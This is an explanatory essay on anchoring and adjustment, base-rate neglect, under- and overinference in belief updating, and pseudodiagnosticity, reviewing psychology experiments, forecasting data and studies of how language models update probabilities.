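If people move away from an anchor in steps, anyone who has to answer early should still be close to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, stated this as a formula:

adjustment after time t = number of steps completed by time t × size of each step

The adjustment grows until the person is satisfied and stops. This has been compared to a frog crossing a road, which may fall short because its jumps are small or because it makes too few. Four studies with 898 people tested the prediction about time.

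| Task | People | Time limit | Usual anchoring effect | Stronger with less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of rivers | 180 | 2 minutes for 30 rivers | Yes | No |
| Distances between cities, marked on a line | 290 | 4 to 22 seconds each | No, reversed | No |
| Number of times the letter b appears, from two options | 60 | 1 second each | No | No |
| Height of the tallest redwood, members of the United Nations, top speed of a cat | 368 | 7 seconds each | Yes | No |

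Overall, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. Röseler and colleagues concluded that the model is wrong in its current form.

The result counts against the model, but less strongly than the total of 898 people suggests. Two of the studies found no ordinary anchoring effect, so time pressure had nothing to strengthen. In the city study, people overshot, so that raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. In the river study, the time limit may not have made people think faster about each river. Those without a limit took about 9 seconds per river. Most of those with a limit finished only 12 to 17 of the 30 rivers in about two minutes, or 7 to 10 seconds each.

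The study with the redwood and the cat is the best evidence of the four, because the time limit cut the average answering time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2. However, it was the only one that didn't tell people whether the true answer was above or below the anchor. If Simmons and colleagues are right, people who aren't told this may move back toward the anchor as well as away from it, so extra time won't necessarily take them further from it. Röseler and colleagues now favour a model in which people adjust in both directions.

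There is also some evidence that people adjust in steps. In a 2020 study by Frech and colleagues, described by Röseler and colleagues, people in a price negotiation recorded each adjustment they made. They moved steadily away from the anchor, in smaller and smaller steps. This shows that people can adjust this way, but recording every step may have encouraged it.

### Other explanations

Röseler and colleagues consider selective accessibility falsified, partly because other researchers failed to replicate one of its key results. The metastudy found that it fitted the data less well than adjustment. Another theory is that an anchor distorts the scale. For example, someone who has just considered whether a giraffe weighs 15 pounds may think 1,000 pounds sounds too heavy. If so, considering other numbers should remove the effect. But when Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*,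 had people compare thirteen objects with thirteen random numbers before making any estimates, each number still influenced the estimate for its own object.

People may also avoid adjustments that feel extreme. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons tested this in seven studies with 5,279 people, reported in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*. In one study, participants saw an expert's prediction of the total points in a basketball game and then made their own. They knew that the last digit of their phone number determined how far they could move from the expert's figure. When the limit was 6 points, they moved the full 6 in 44% of cases. When it was 15 points, they moved 6 or more in 57%. A six-point change presumably felt more extreme when it was the largest one allowed. If people simply stopped at the first plausible score, the limit should not have affected how often they moved at least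 6 points.

This experiment shows that an irrelevant limit affects how much people adjust, but not that they adjust too little. The expert predictions came from betting markets with a good record, so most participants would probably have done best to leave them unchanged. Many of those who changed them by six points or more probably adjusted too much.

Anchoring is also stronger when people are less certain about the quantity. People judge large quantities less precisely than small ones, so a wider range of answers seems plausible for large ones. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2022) reports 11 experiments in which 3,552 people estimated things like the number of dots in a picture or what they would pay for a hotel room. Anchoring grew with the size of the quantity. Noise in people's judgments made anchoring stronger but did not cause it. This fits the metastudy's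 finding that people who felt they knew more about a subject were less affected by anchors.

Stopping early may even be rational. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) argues that people should keep adjusting only while the expected gain in accuracy is worth the time. Participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave, and lost points for slow answers, for errors, for both or for neither. In the experiment with provided anchors, they moved 24.5% of the way from the anchor to the bus's actual departure time when only slowness was penalized, and 44.4% when only errors were. The study was small, with 43 people after exclusions, but they chose how long to think, unlike the participants in the clock experiments.

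Those percentages make people look more biased than they were. The departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have predicted too long a delay for the most punctual buses and too short a one for the latest, and by this measure would have moved only part of the way to the truth. Better evidence of bias is that people predicted an average delay of 12.1 minutes after a high anchor and 10.0 minutes after a low one, although the experimenters had assigned the anchors at random.

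### Why a base rate is different

A random number should have no weight in an estimate, but a base rate should have some, because it records what happened in similar cases. If two groups have the same information but start from different random numbers, any difference between their average answers is a bias. Answers should differ, however, when the groups have different base rates, each correct for its own cases, and see evidence of the same strength. The difference between their answers, in log-odds, should then equal the difference between their base rates.

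Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper also describes an experiment in which the gap between two groups' answers was too small. They gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 engineers and lawyers. They told one group that 70 of the 100 were engineers and the other that 30 were. A sketch that is four times as likely to describe an engineer as a lawyer should raise the probability that the person is an engineer from 70% to 90% in the first group and from 30% to 63% in the second. But both groups gave nearly the same probabilities.

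This happened even when the sketch was useless. One described a man called Dick, who was 30, married, able and well liked, which says nothing about whether he is an engineer. Both groups put the probability at 50%, although they answered 70% and 30% correctly when they had no sketch at all. They had a good starting number and abandoned it for no reason. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Advice to move further from the starting number would not have helped these people, who needed to stay where they were. (Experiments in which the likelihood ratio is known can show which error is more common.)

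A forecaster's distance from the base rate can't show whether they adjusted too little. Suppose the base rate is 10% and a forecaster, after studying the case, says 20%. This multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 1/9 to 1/4. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, the answer should be 36%, and the forecaster has moved only half as far as they should in log-odds. If the ratio is 2, the answer should be 18%, so 20% is about right. If the ratio is 1.5, the answer should be 14%, and the forecaster has moved too far.

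Known outcomes provide another check. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to choose high or low values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the odds against the true value being more extreme were 9 to 1. A second group judged the odds for these values. Their median answer was only 3 to 1, perhaps because they started from even odds and adjusted too little. Both groups were wrong, but the second group, which stayed closer to even odds, was more accurate. Events to which it gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, while events that the first group considered 10% likely happened 24% of the time.

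Anchoring can still mislead a forecaster in the choice of base rate. Suppose two reference classes are equally reasonable, one with a base rate of 5% and the other with 20%, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 in both. A forecaster who finds only the first class will reach 14%, and one who finds only the second will reach 43%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but their answers depend on which base rate they found first. A forecaster who finds both and weights them equally should start from 12.5% and finish at 30%.

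## How far people and language models move when the evidence has a known strength

How far someone should move from a base rate depends on the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is rarely known outside a laboratory. In the 1960s the psychologists Ward Edwards and Larry Phillips avoided this problem by drawing coloured chips from urns whose contents the participants knew. Dozens of later experiments have used the same design. In most of them people move too little, but they also give the base rate too little weight, and they move too far when the evidence is weak.

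### Chips from an urn

Edwards published an example in 1968 that uses two urns. One contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other contains 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. The task is to estimate the chance that they came from the mostly red urn.

Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red urn, and each blue chip has a ratio of 3/7, so each blue chip cancels a red one. That leaves four red chips, and 7/3 to the fourth power is about 30. The prior odds are even, so the posterior odds are about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. According to Edwards, most people say 70% or 80%. An answer of 70% would be right if they had seen only one red chip.

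Moving less than the likelihood ratio warrants is called underinference, and moving more is overinference. In *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, Benjamin (2018) reviewed fifty years of these experiments and found, to his surprise, that underinference was "by far the dominant direction of bias".

People seem to misjudge the evidence partly because they look at the proportion of red chips, when only the difference between the numbers of the two colours matters. Kahneman and Tversky showed this in 1972 with two decks of cards. One deck was two-thirds a's and one-third b's, and the other was the reverse. Different groups saw samples of different sizes, each with twice as many a's as b's.

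| Sample | Correct probability of the mostly-a deck | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a's and 2 b's | 80% | 68% |
| 8 a's and 4 b's | 94% | 70% |
| 40 a's and 20 b's | 99.9999% | 70% |

Other experiments have found that people do take some account of sample size, though much less than they should.

### Grether's model

The economist David Grether introduced a simple way to describe these errors in 1980. It adds two exponents to Bayes' rule:

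**reported odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d**

On the log scale the exponents become multipliers, so the reported log-odds are c times the weight of the evidence plus d times the prior log-odds. In Bayes' rule, c and d are both 1. If c is below 1, the person underinfers. With a c of 0.5, for example, they treat a likelihood ratio of 100 as if it were 10. If d is below 1, they give the prior odds less weight than Bayes' rule does, which is base-rate neglect. The model gives 80%, the most common answer to the taxicab problem, when c is 1 and d is 0.

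When the urns are equally likely, the prior odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so any error must come from c. Benjamin used this to estimate c from such problems in 16 papers. The average was 0.20 overall and 0.38 in the experiments that paid people for accuracy. When people saw only one chip, the average was 0.70 overall and 0.86 with payment.

These figures differ so much because c falls as the sample grows and as each chip becomes more informative. The average of 0.20 comes from a line fitted to all the problems, and the problems with the most extreme correct answers, where people fall furthest short, have the most influence on its slope. Applying 0.20 to a forecaster who has just read one news report would be a mistake.

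Underinference can be large enough to change a conclusion. If the prior odds are 1 to 20 and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20, the correct probability is 50%. Someone with a c of 0.38 who uses the base rate correctly will treat the ratio as 3.1 and answer 13.5%.

Experiments have produced conflicting evidence about why people revise their estimates too little. People may apply Bayes' rule fairly well, but to the wrong likelihoods. In a 1968 study by Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards, 24 students estimated how often each urn would produce each possible sample. They overestimated how often unlikely samples would occur, which would make any sample seem like weaker evidence than it was. The posterior odds they had given earlier closely matched the odds these estimates implied. Other explanations are that people combine the numbers badly or dislike giving answers near 0% or 100%.

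The statistician Robert Winkler and the meteorologist Allan Murphy objected in 1973 that underinference may be a sensible habit from everyday life, where successive observations often overlap, as when ten newspaper stories are based on one press release. Benjamin replies that nobody has established what real-world evidence is typically like, and that people make similar errors with coin tosses, which they understand well. Overlap also can't explain why people underinfer from a single chip, although it may explain why they underinfer more from twelve.

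### Why underinference and base-rate neglect can coexist

People can give too little weight to both the base rate and the evidence, because the weights c and d don't have to add up to a fixed total and both can be below 1. The urn experiments therefore don't contradict the engineers and lawyers experiment, in which people ignored the base rate. They would conflict only if giving too little weight to one meant giving too much to the other.

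In the urn experiments, people usually give the prior too little weight. After allowing for errors in c, the weight people give the likelihood ratio, Benjamin estimated d, the weight they give the prior odds, at 0.60 overall and 0.43 in experiments with payment. Under Bayes' rule, both weights would be 1. Of seven experiments that varied the prior, five found that people gave it too little weight and two found that they gave it too much.

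The table shows the effect of each error, using the estimates from experiments with payment. It is only an illustration because c and d vary from problem to problem.

| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Correct answer | Underinference only (c = 0.38) | Both errors (c = 0.38, d = 0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 21.6% |
| 1 to 20 | 3 | 13.0% | 7.1% | 29.5% |
| 1 to 20 | 20 | 50.0% | 13.5% | 46.3% |
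| 1 to 20 | 400 | 95.2% | 32.8% | 72.9% |
| 20 to 1 | 20 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 91.9% |

With prior odds of 1 to 20 and a likelihood ratio of 20, the errors of giving too little weight to the base rate and too little to the evidence almost cancel. With a ratio of 3, a person who makes both errors gives an answer that is far too high, because underweighting the base rate raises the answer more than underweighting the evidence lowers it. When the evidence agrees with the base rate, as in the last row, both errors pull the answer towards 50%.

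Differences in base rates help to explain why psychologists once thought people revised their beliefs too little and later thought they revised them too much. Edwards mostly used even priors, where base-rate neglect has no effect. Kahneman and Tversky's famous problems often combined a low base rate with evidence for the unlikely hypothesis, and base-rate neglect makes people move too far in such cases.

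The errors also build up when evidence arrives piece by piece. People seem to update after each piece, using their last answer as the new prior. After two pieces of evidence with ratios L₁ and L₂, the model gives

reported odds = L₂^c × L₁^(cd) × (prior odds)^(d²)

Each update discounts the original prior and all earlier evidence again, so the original prior is discounted most often. Across the studies that measured these weights, c, the weight on new evidence, averaged 0.53, and d, the weight on the current prior, averaged 0.88. At those values, the original prior keeps only 28% of its proper weight after ten updates. Someone who starts at even odds and sees ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, should reach 99.9% but would reach only 90%. More evidence of the same strength would never move them above 96%.

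In several studies, a third to a half of the participants did not change their answer at all after a given piece of evidence, so the average change leaves out a lot about how individuals responded.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Most urn experiments used fairly informative chips. In the experiments with a single chip and symmetric urns, the likelihood ratio was never below 1.5. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler suspected that people would move too far if the evidence were weaker.

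Researchers told 500 people about two decks of cards, a green one with more spades than diamonds and a purple one with the proportions reversed. A computer chose a deck at random and showed one card. The card's likelihood ratio ranged from 1.02 to about 20. Participants estimated the probability that each deck had been chosen, with a chance of a bonus that depended on their accuracy.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, and they moved further for stronger cards, but the differences were too small. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, measured in log-odds, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The average response is close to

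perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. By this formula people treat a ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16, and a ratio of 20 as about 7.6. From even odds, the weaker card would take them to 53.7% instead of 52.4%, and the stronger one to 88% instead of 95%.

People switch from overinference to underinference at a likelihood ratio somewhere between 1.5 and about 2. Augenblick and colleagues saw overinference when the ratio was below 1.5, and their fitted curve puts the switch at about 1.8. In a second experiment with another 500 people, which also varied the prior, the switch came at about 2.1.

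Their explanation is that people can easily tell which way the evidence points but not how strong it is, so they estimate its strength roughly and, knowing the estimate is rough, shade it towards a moderate value. This raises their estimates for weak evidence and lowers them for strong evidence. The pattern was more pronounced in people whose answers were less consistent, and it shrank with practice. When the two decks were identical, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from a reluctance to leave an answer unchanged.

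In the second experiment, d was about 0.94 to 0.98, which indicates much less base-rate neglect than Benjamin found. The experiment set the prior by adding decks, so that the green deck was one of two, three or four. This may have made the base rate harder to overlook. A forecaster can do something similar by writing the base rate as a count of cases.

Urn problems resemble a maths exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also tested 500 basketball fans. Each fan learned the score, the time left and one team's probability of winning, then read that a player had made or missed a shot and gave a new probability. The researchers compared these answers with those of a calculator based on past games. A first-quarter shot usually has little effect on who will win, and fans gave such shots about 1.6 times as much weight as they should have. Shots matter much more in the fourth quarter, when fans gave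 them less than two-thirds of the correct weight. The shift from overreaction to underreaction came around the third quarter.

Betting and financial markets show a similar pattern, although nobody can observe the likelihood ratio of each piece of news. The test applies Augenblick and Rabin's measure of movement to each stretch of a game or contract. If p is the probability implied by the price, a Bayesian's movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p). A probability that goes from 50% to 53% and back to 50% has moved without reducing uncertainty. In about 260,000 sporting events, prices moved too much early in games and too little near the end. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved too much until about ten trading days before expiry, and then too little.

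The market results are weaker evidence than the card experiments because base-rate neglect can also produce too much movement, and because prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs. The results still suggest that the pattern holds when people have a lot of money at stake.

### Questions with more than two answers

Urn experiments usually have two possible answers, but many forecasting questions have several. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, varied the number of bags a ball might have come from. With two equally likely bags, people generally moved too little. With three, most people moved too far, and that share kept rising as the number of bags increased to eleven.

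Ba and colleagues illustrate the problem with an asset that may be good or bad. A good one has a 70% chance of rising in price and a bad one has a 30% chance. If the two are equally likely and the price rises, the probability that the asset is good should go from 50% to 70%. Suppose there are also three intermediate types, with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and all five types are equally likely. After a rise, the probability of the best type should go only from 20% to 28%, because a rise is almost as likely for the types just below it. Ba and colleagues argue that people can't keep all five types in mind, so they concentrate on the one that best fits the news and give it too much probability.

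They also found that people overreacted to surprising news and underreacted to news they expected. Some even moved the wrong way. Grether's model can produce the same result through base-rate neglect. If an asset has an 80% chance of being good and its price then rises, the correct answer is 90%. With a c of 0.86 and a d of 0.43, the model gives 79%, so good news would slightly lower the person's confidence.

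### Forecasters in a tournament

The best data on real forecasters come from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed more than 400,000 of its forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps, while less accurate ones tended to re-enter their first answer or make a few large changes.

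This does not prove that large updates are a mistake. The people who took small steps did better because of their initial forecasts, and someone who starts near the right answer has less reason to move. The study also measured steps in percentage points, so a move from 2% to 6% counts as smaller than a move from 50% to 60%, even though it takes a likelihood ratio of about 3 rather than 1.5.

An experiment within the tournament gives better evidence. In Scientific American, the researchers report that they gave about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, an hour of training in prediction. The trained forecasters made smaller, more frequent updates and were more accurate than the untrained group. Atanasov and colleagues found that the smaller updates accounted for part of the gain in accuracy. But the researchers randomised the training, not the size of the updates, and the trained forecasters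 may also have made better first forecasts.

These results fit the card experiments reasonably well. Most daily news about a question that will take months to settle is weak evidence, which people tend to overrate. In Augenblick and Rabin's study, people from the same forecasting project moved their probabilities 20% more than Bayes' rule predicts. Small updates make sense for weak news, but a forecaster who makes only small updates will adjust too slowly when a decisive fact arrives.

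### Language models

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared how much language models changed their probabilities with how much Bayes' rule required. Every model changed its probabilities too little. Larger models were much more consistent with the rule, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. The paper suggests that some of the shortfall may be due to its choice of evidence, to which the models assigned low probability.

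Comparisons of language models with people have given mixed results. *BASIL* (2025), a paper about models that defer too much to their users, cites earlier work in which language models departed from Bayes' rule more than people did. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It gave GPT-4o and Claude a study first run on people, asking each model for a prior, the two likelihoods and a posterior. The posteriors were close to those that Bayes' rule gives from the models' own priors and likelihoods.

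The models' answers were roughly consistent, but the likelihoods behind them were far too extreme. In one of the experiments, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned zero probability to the evidence if the hypothesis was false. An infinite ratio takes any prior above zero to 100%, and most of the models' posteriors were 95% or higher, so the consistency test was easy to pass. A forecaster who gets a Bayesian calculation from a model should check the likelihoods before the arithmetic.

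*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had language models judge a defendant's guilt as evidence came in. The large models' probabilities were moderately correlated with the correct ones, and errors remained even when the researchers told the models to update by Bayes' rule. When the researchers instead gave the large models particular values of c and d, the models' answers shifted as Grether's model predicts.

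Training works better, and what the model trains on matters. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2 9B, a small model, on a five-round task. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences for price, duration, stops and departure time stay the same, so each choice is evidence about them. The benchmark is an ideal Bayesian program.

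| Version of the model | Agreement with the ideal Bayesian choice |
|---|---|
| Before training on the task | About one-third, the rate expected by chance |
| Trained on the user's true choices | 69% |
| Trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations | 84% |

The program's recommendations were sometimes wrong because it couldn't be certain of the user's tastes, but they were better training material than the right answers. Each recommendation is what a good reasoner would conclude from the evidence so far, while the true choice also depends on facts that nobody could have inferred. Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated the models' beliefs from their internal activity and found that the model trained on true choices contained more information about the user's tastes than it used in its recommendations.

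Martin and Gettys found a similar result in people in 1969. They told one group of participants the correct probability after each problem and told another group only which answer was true. The group that learned the correct probabilities underinferred less. This suggests that forecasters may learn more from comparing their reasoning with a careful calculation than from finding out whether the event happened.

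### When to adjust more

"Adjust more" is good advice when the question has two possible answers and the evidence is strong and made up of several independent pieces that point the same way. Suppose the base rate is 5% and there are four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. The combined likelihood ratio is 256, so the probability should be 93%. Someone with a c of 0.38 would say 30%, even if they used the base rate correctly.

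Advice to adjust more makes forecasts worse when the evidence is weak. Ten independent news items, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, should move a probability from 50% to 62%. A forecaster who overrates each item as much as people did in the first card experiment will reach 71%, and trying to adjust more will push the estimate even higher. The risk of overadjusting is greater when a question has many possible answers and one of them fits the latest news especially well.

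It also does harm when the real error is base-rate neglect. In the earlier example with prior odds of 1 to 20 and a ratio of 3, a person who makes both errors says 29.5% when the correct answer is 13%. If they are told, correctly, that they have underrated the evidence, and they fix only that error, they will say 45%. They need to account for the base rate first.

Training can teach people to adjust more without teaching them when to do so. In a 1975 study, Donnell and DuCharme told participants the correct probability after each of 60 urn problems, and their underinference disappeared, mostly within the first ten. The trained participants then overinferred on a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right.

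## Neglecting how likely the evidence is under the alternative

In the urn experiments, participants knew how often each urn would produce each colour. Outside the laboratory, people have to find the likelihoods themselves, and many look only for the one under the hypothesis they already have in mind. They then treat evidence as support because it fits that hypothesis, without asking how well it fits the alternative. Psychologists call this pseudodiagnosticity. We can't tell whether evidence supports a hypothesis from its probability under that hypothesis alone. If that probability is 90%, the likelihood ratio is 9 when the probability under the alternative is 10%, 1 when it is 90%, and 0.9 when it is 100%.

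### The pot and the two islands

Michael Doherty, Clifford Mynatt, Ryan Tweney and Michael Schiavo described the error in 1979. Their participants imagined being undersea explorers who had found a pot from one of two islands. They knew two features of the pot and could look up two of four figures for the percentage of each island's pots with each feature. To get a likelihood ratio, they had to look up the same feature for both islands. *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues, 1981) reports that the "overwhelming majority" did not do so.

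They then gave a similar task to 167 students. The first pot had a wide mouth and a curved handle, and was equally likely to have come from either island. Stickers covered these figures:

| Feature | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

Wide mouths and curved handles are both more common on Shell Island than on Coral Island. If the two features are independent, the probability that the pot came from Shell Island is 55%. But a student who uncovered both figures for Coral Island would learn that most of its pots have wide mouths and most have curved handles, and might well decide that the pot came from there.

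Among students whose only help was hearing the right answer after each problem, 20% chose a matching pair of figures on the first problem and 33% on the fourth. Choosing two stickers at random would produce a matching pair a third of the time. At the end, only 28 of the 167 students could explain why one needs the same feature from both islands.

### A second question about the same car

*A Rarity Heuristic for Hypothesis Testing* (Feeney, Evans and Venn, 2000) reprints a later problem by Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan. You have to work out whether your sister's car is a model X or a model Y. You know that it does over 25 miles per gallon and has gone two years without a serious breakdown. You are told that 65% of Xs do over 25 miles per gallon, and you may ask for one more figure.

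| Figure | People who asked for it |
|---|---|
| Percentage of Ys that do over 25 miles per gallon | 28% |
| Percentage of Xs with no major problems in two years | 59% |
| Percentage of Ys with no major problems in two years | 13% |

The original verdict was that only the first of these is useful. Suppose the two models are equally likely, 65% of Xs do over 25 miles per gallon, and the only evidence is that this car does too. If 25% of Ys do over 25 miles per gallon, the likelihood ratio is 65/25, or 2.6, so the mileage favours X and raises its probability to 72%. If 90% of Ys do, the ratio is 65/90, or 0.72, so the mileage favours Y and the probability of X falls to 42%.

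Some people may think they already know the figure for Y because they assume the figures for X and Y must add up to 100%. If 65% of Xs get over 25 miles per gallon, they may conclude that 35% of Ys do. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, clearly told 155 students that such figures could add up to anything. More of them than usual then chose the corresponding figure for Y, but the error persisted.

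People also know something about the alternative. Few cars can exceed 165 miles per hour, so learning that 95% of Xs can is good evidence for X even without data on Y, but learning that 95% of Xs have a radio is not, because most Ys will have one too. Feeney and colleagues found that students asked a second question about X in an average of 1.7 out of four problems when the feature they knew about was rare, and 2.2 when it was common. But the students seemed to be following a crude rule, because rarity had much the same effect when the problem described both cars as sports cars, for which a high top speed is not unusual.

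### The case for the participants

In *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* (2009), Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi argue that the popular choice in the car problem is the better one. They assume that the person only wants to name the right car and that the two features are independent for each model. They also assume that each unknown percentage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that knowing one percentage doesn't help predict the others.

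Each unknown figure then averages 50%. The probability that a car has both features is on average 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325 for an X and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a Y. The odds are 1.3 to 1 in favour of X, so someone who asks nothing further should say X and will be right 57% of the time. The value of a question is how much it raises that chance of being right.

| Question | Chance of naming the right car |
|---|---|
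| None | 57% |
| Reliability of X | 65% |
| Mileage of Y | 62% |
| Reliability of Y | 62% |

A question helps only if its answer could change the person's mind, and in this case a bad answer about X would change it more than a good answer about Y. If only 10% of Xs were free of major problems, the probability that the car is a Y would rise to 79%, compared with 58% if 90% of Ys got over 25 miles per gallon.

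When the experimenters gave the mileage figure for X as 35%, making Y more likely than X, the best question was about Y, and 57% of people asked about Y. Crupi and colleagues don't conclude that people calculate which question is best. Participants may just ask about whichever hypothesis seems more likely, and the experiments can't distinguish that habit from good reasoning. They write that the evidence for the bias "turns out to have been nondiagnostic".

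Forecasters usually need a probability rather than a choice between two answers, which weakens the defence but does not overturn it. One can score a probability by its squared error, the square of its distance from 1 if the hypothesis is true and from 0 if it is false. Under the same assumptions, the expected squared error is 0.246 with no further question, 0.221 after asking about the reliability of X, and 0.223 after asking about the mileage of Y, so the two questions are almost equally good.

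The base rate also affects which missing figure could change the decision. In an example from *Pseudodiagnosticity misdiagnosed?* (Bond, Ormerod and Ball, 2013), divers have found 900 pots from Coral Island and 100 from Shell Island, and 90% of the Coral pots have curved handles. A pot of unknown origin has curved handles and is made of smooth clay. Even if every Shell pot has both features, Coral Island is the better guess unless fewer than about 12% of its pots are made of smooth clay. Learning what percentage of Coral pots are made of smooth clay could therefore change the decision, but learning what percentage of Shell pots have curved handles almost certainly could not.

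The weakest assumption in the defence is that the figure for X gives no information about the figure for Y. Cars sold at the same time tend to resemble one another, and so do pots from neighbouring islands, as the table of stickers shows. If 80% of Xs run for two years without trouble, the figure for Ys is probably high as well, so knowing the figure for X does little to identify the car. If the two models are always equally reliable, asking about X's reliability is worthless, as Doherty and his colleagues said. Asking about Y's mileage would still be useful if the models differed in mileage.

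Defenders of the original verdict have also answered with ranges of probability instead of averages. In the car problem, if we know only that 65% of Xs do over 25 miles per gallon, the probability of X given the mileage is somewhere between 39% and 100%. Learning the mileage figure for Y reduces this range to a single number. If we instead learn that 80% of Xs are reliable and count both features, the range widens to 34% to 100%, so the popular choice has made us less certain. This comparison is not quite fair, because it counts reliability in one case and ignores it in the other. If we counted both features after learning Y's mileage, the range would be 0% to 100%, since we would know nothing about the reliability of either car.

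The dispute is about which question to ask if forecasters can ask only one, but they can usually ask more. Stopping after the first likelihood is hard to defend when the forecaster could have obtained both.

Testing cases that should fit the favoured hypothesis is often a sensible way to begin. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this a positive test strategy and explain when it fails. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, knowing that 2, 4, 6 obeyed it. Someone who suspected "numbers increasing by 2" might try 6, 8, 10 and hear that it fits. But the actual rule was "increasing numbers", so every such test would succeed under either rule and had a likelihood ratio of 1. If the rule had been "three even numbers", the same kind of test could have exposed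 the mistake, because 1, 3, 5 also increases by 2 but would not have fitted.

### Predicting effects and diagnosing causes

Whether people neglect alternatives may depend on the direction in which they reason. In *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman found that people neglected other causes when judging how likely a cause was to lead to an effect, but not when judging how likely an observed effect was to have come from that cause. This was true of medical professionals reasoning about mental disorders and of undergraduates in two further studies.

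Suppose a drug gives 30% of patients a headache, and 20% would have had one that day anyway. If the two causes act independently, 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% of patients who take the drug will have a headache. Someone who considers only the drug will estimate 30%.

This matters for likelihood ratios because both likelihoods are predictions. If a headache is used as evidence that a patient took the drug, the correct ratio is 44/20, or 2.2. A forecaster who forgets that people on the drug also get ordinary headaches will use 30/20, or 1.5, and underrate the evidence. Neglecting alternatives can therefore make evidence look too weak as well as too strong.

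The finding about diagnosis seems to conflict with the pot and car experiments, in which people had to work back from evidence to its source. Familiarity may explain the difference. Clinicians know many causes of a symptom, and students know many reasons why someone might do something, but "car Y" brings nothing to mind.

### Getting people to consider the alternative

People do much better when they can see both likelihoods. In an experiment by Skov and Sherman, which Doherty and colleagues describe in their 1996 paper, participants had to find out whether an invisible creature was a Glom or a Fizo. They had a list showing what percentage of each species had each feature. Hula hoops were worn by 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos, while 28% of Gloms and 32% of Fizos ate iron ore. Most people asked about features like hula hoops, which distinguish the species better. By contrast, when 65 advanced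 medical students had to seek out the second likelihood themselves, only 11 chose it on both of two problems.

People are also more likely to ask how probable the evidence is under an alternative when that alternative is named. Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2015), in *Why do people fail to consider alternative hypotheses in judgments under uncertainty?*, asked 900 people to imagine they were doctors deciding whether a patient with a red rash had a disease called Buragamo. Participants could ask for any of four figures: the base rates of Buragamo and of the alternative, and how often each produces a rash. When the instructions mentioned no other disease, 22.7% asked for only the two likelihoods, meaning how often each produces a rash. Saying that "a number of diseases" could cause the rash raised this only to 25.7%, while naming another disease, Terragaxis, raised it to 50.7%.

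But this remedy also reduced the share of people who asked for the base rate of Buragamo, from about 32% to 18.5%. Bayes' rule requires both likelihoods and a base rate, and only about 7% of those who read about Terragaxis asked for all three, compared with 8% of those who didn't read about an alternative.

In a second experiment, Hayes and colleagues gave people an 80% base rate and both likelihoods. Most people adjusted in the right direction, though usually too little. But when the rash occurred in 10% of patients with Buragamo and 10% of those without it, people lowered their estimates even though the likelihood ratio was 1. They seem to have counted the rash against Buragamo because it was rare in patients with the disease. Giving people both likelihoods therefore reduces the error but doesn't always prevent it.

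Changing the purpose of the task has had mixed results. When Mynatt and his colleagues asked people which car they would buy, instead of which car a sister owned, 51% asked for the mileage of Y. Other researchers then reworded both problems and found the reverse. Tsiourpas, Vallée-Tourangeau and Kordoutis (2010), in *Determinants of diagnostic and pseudodiagnostic information selection*, removed the 65% figure and let 200 students choose any two of the four figures. In the two versions about making a decision, 66% chose a matching pair, compared with 44% and 28% in the two versions about the sister's car, which differed in the order of the options. Buyers want good mileage, which gives them an obvious reason to compare both models, so these results don't show that they understand likelihood ratios.

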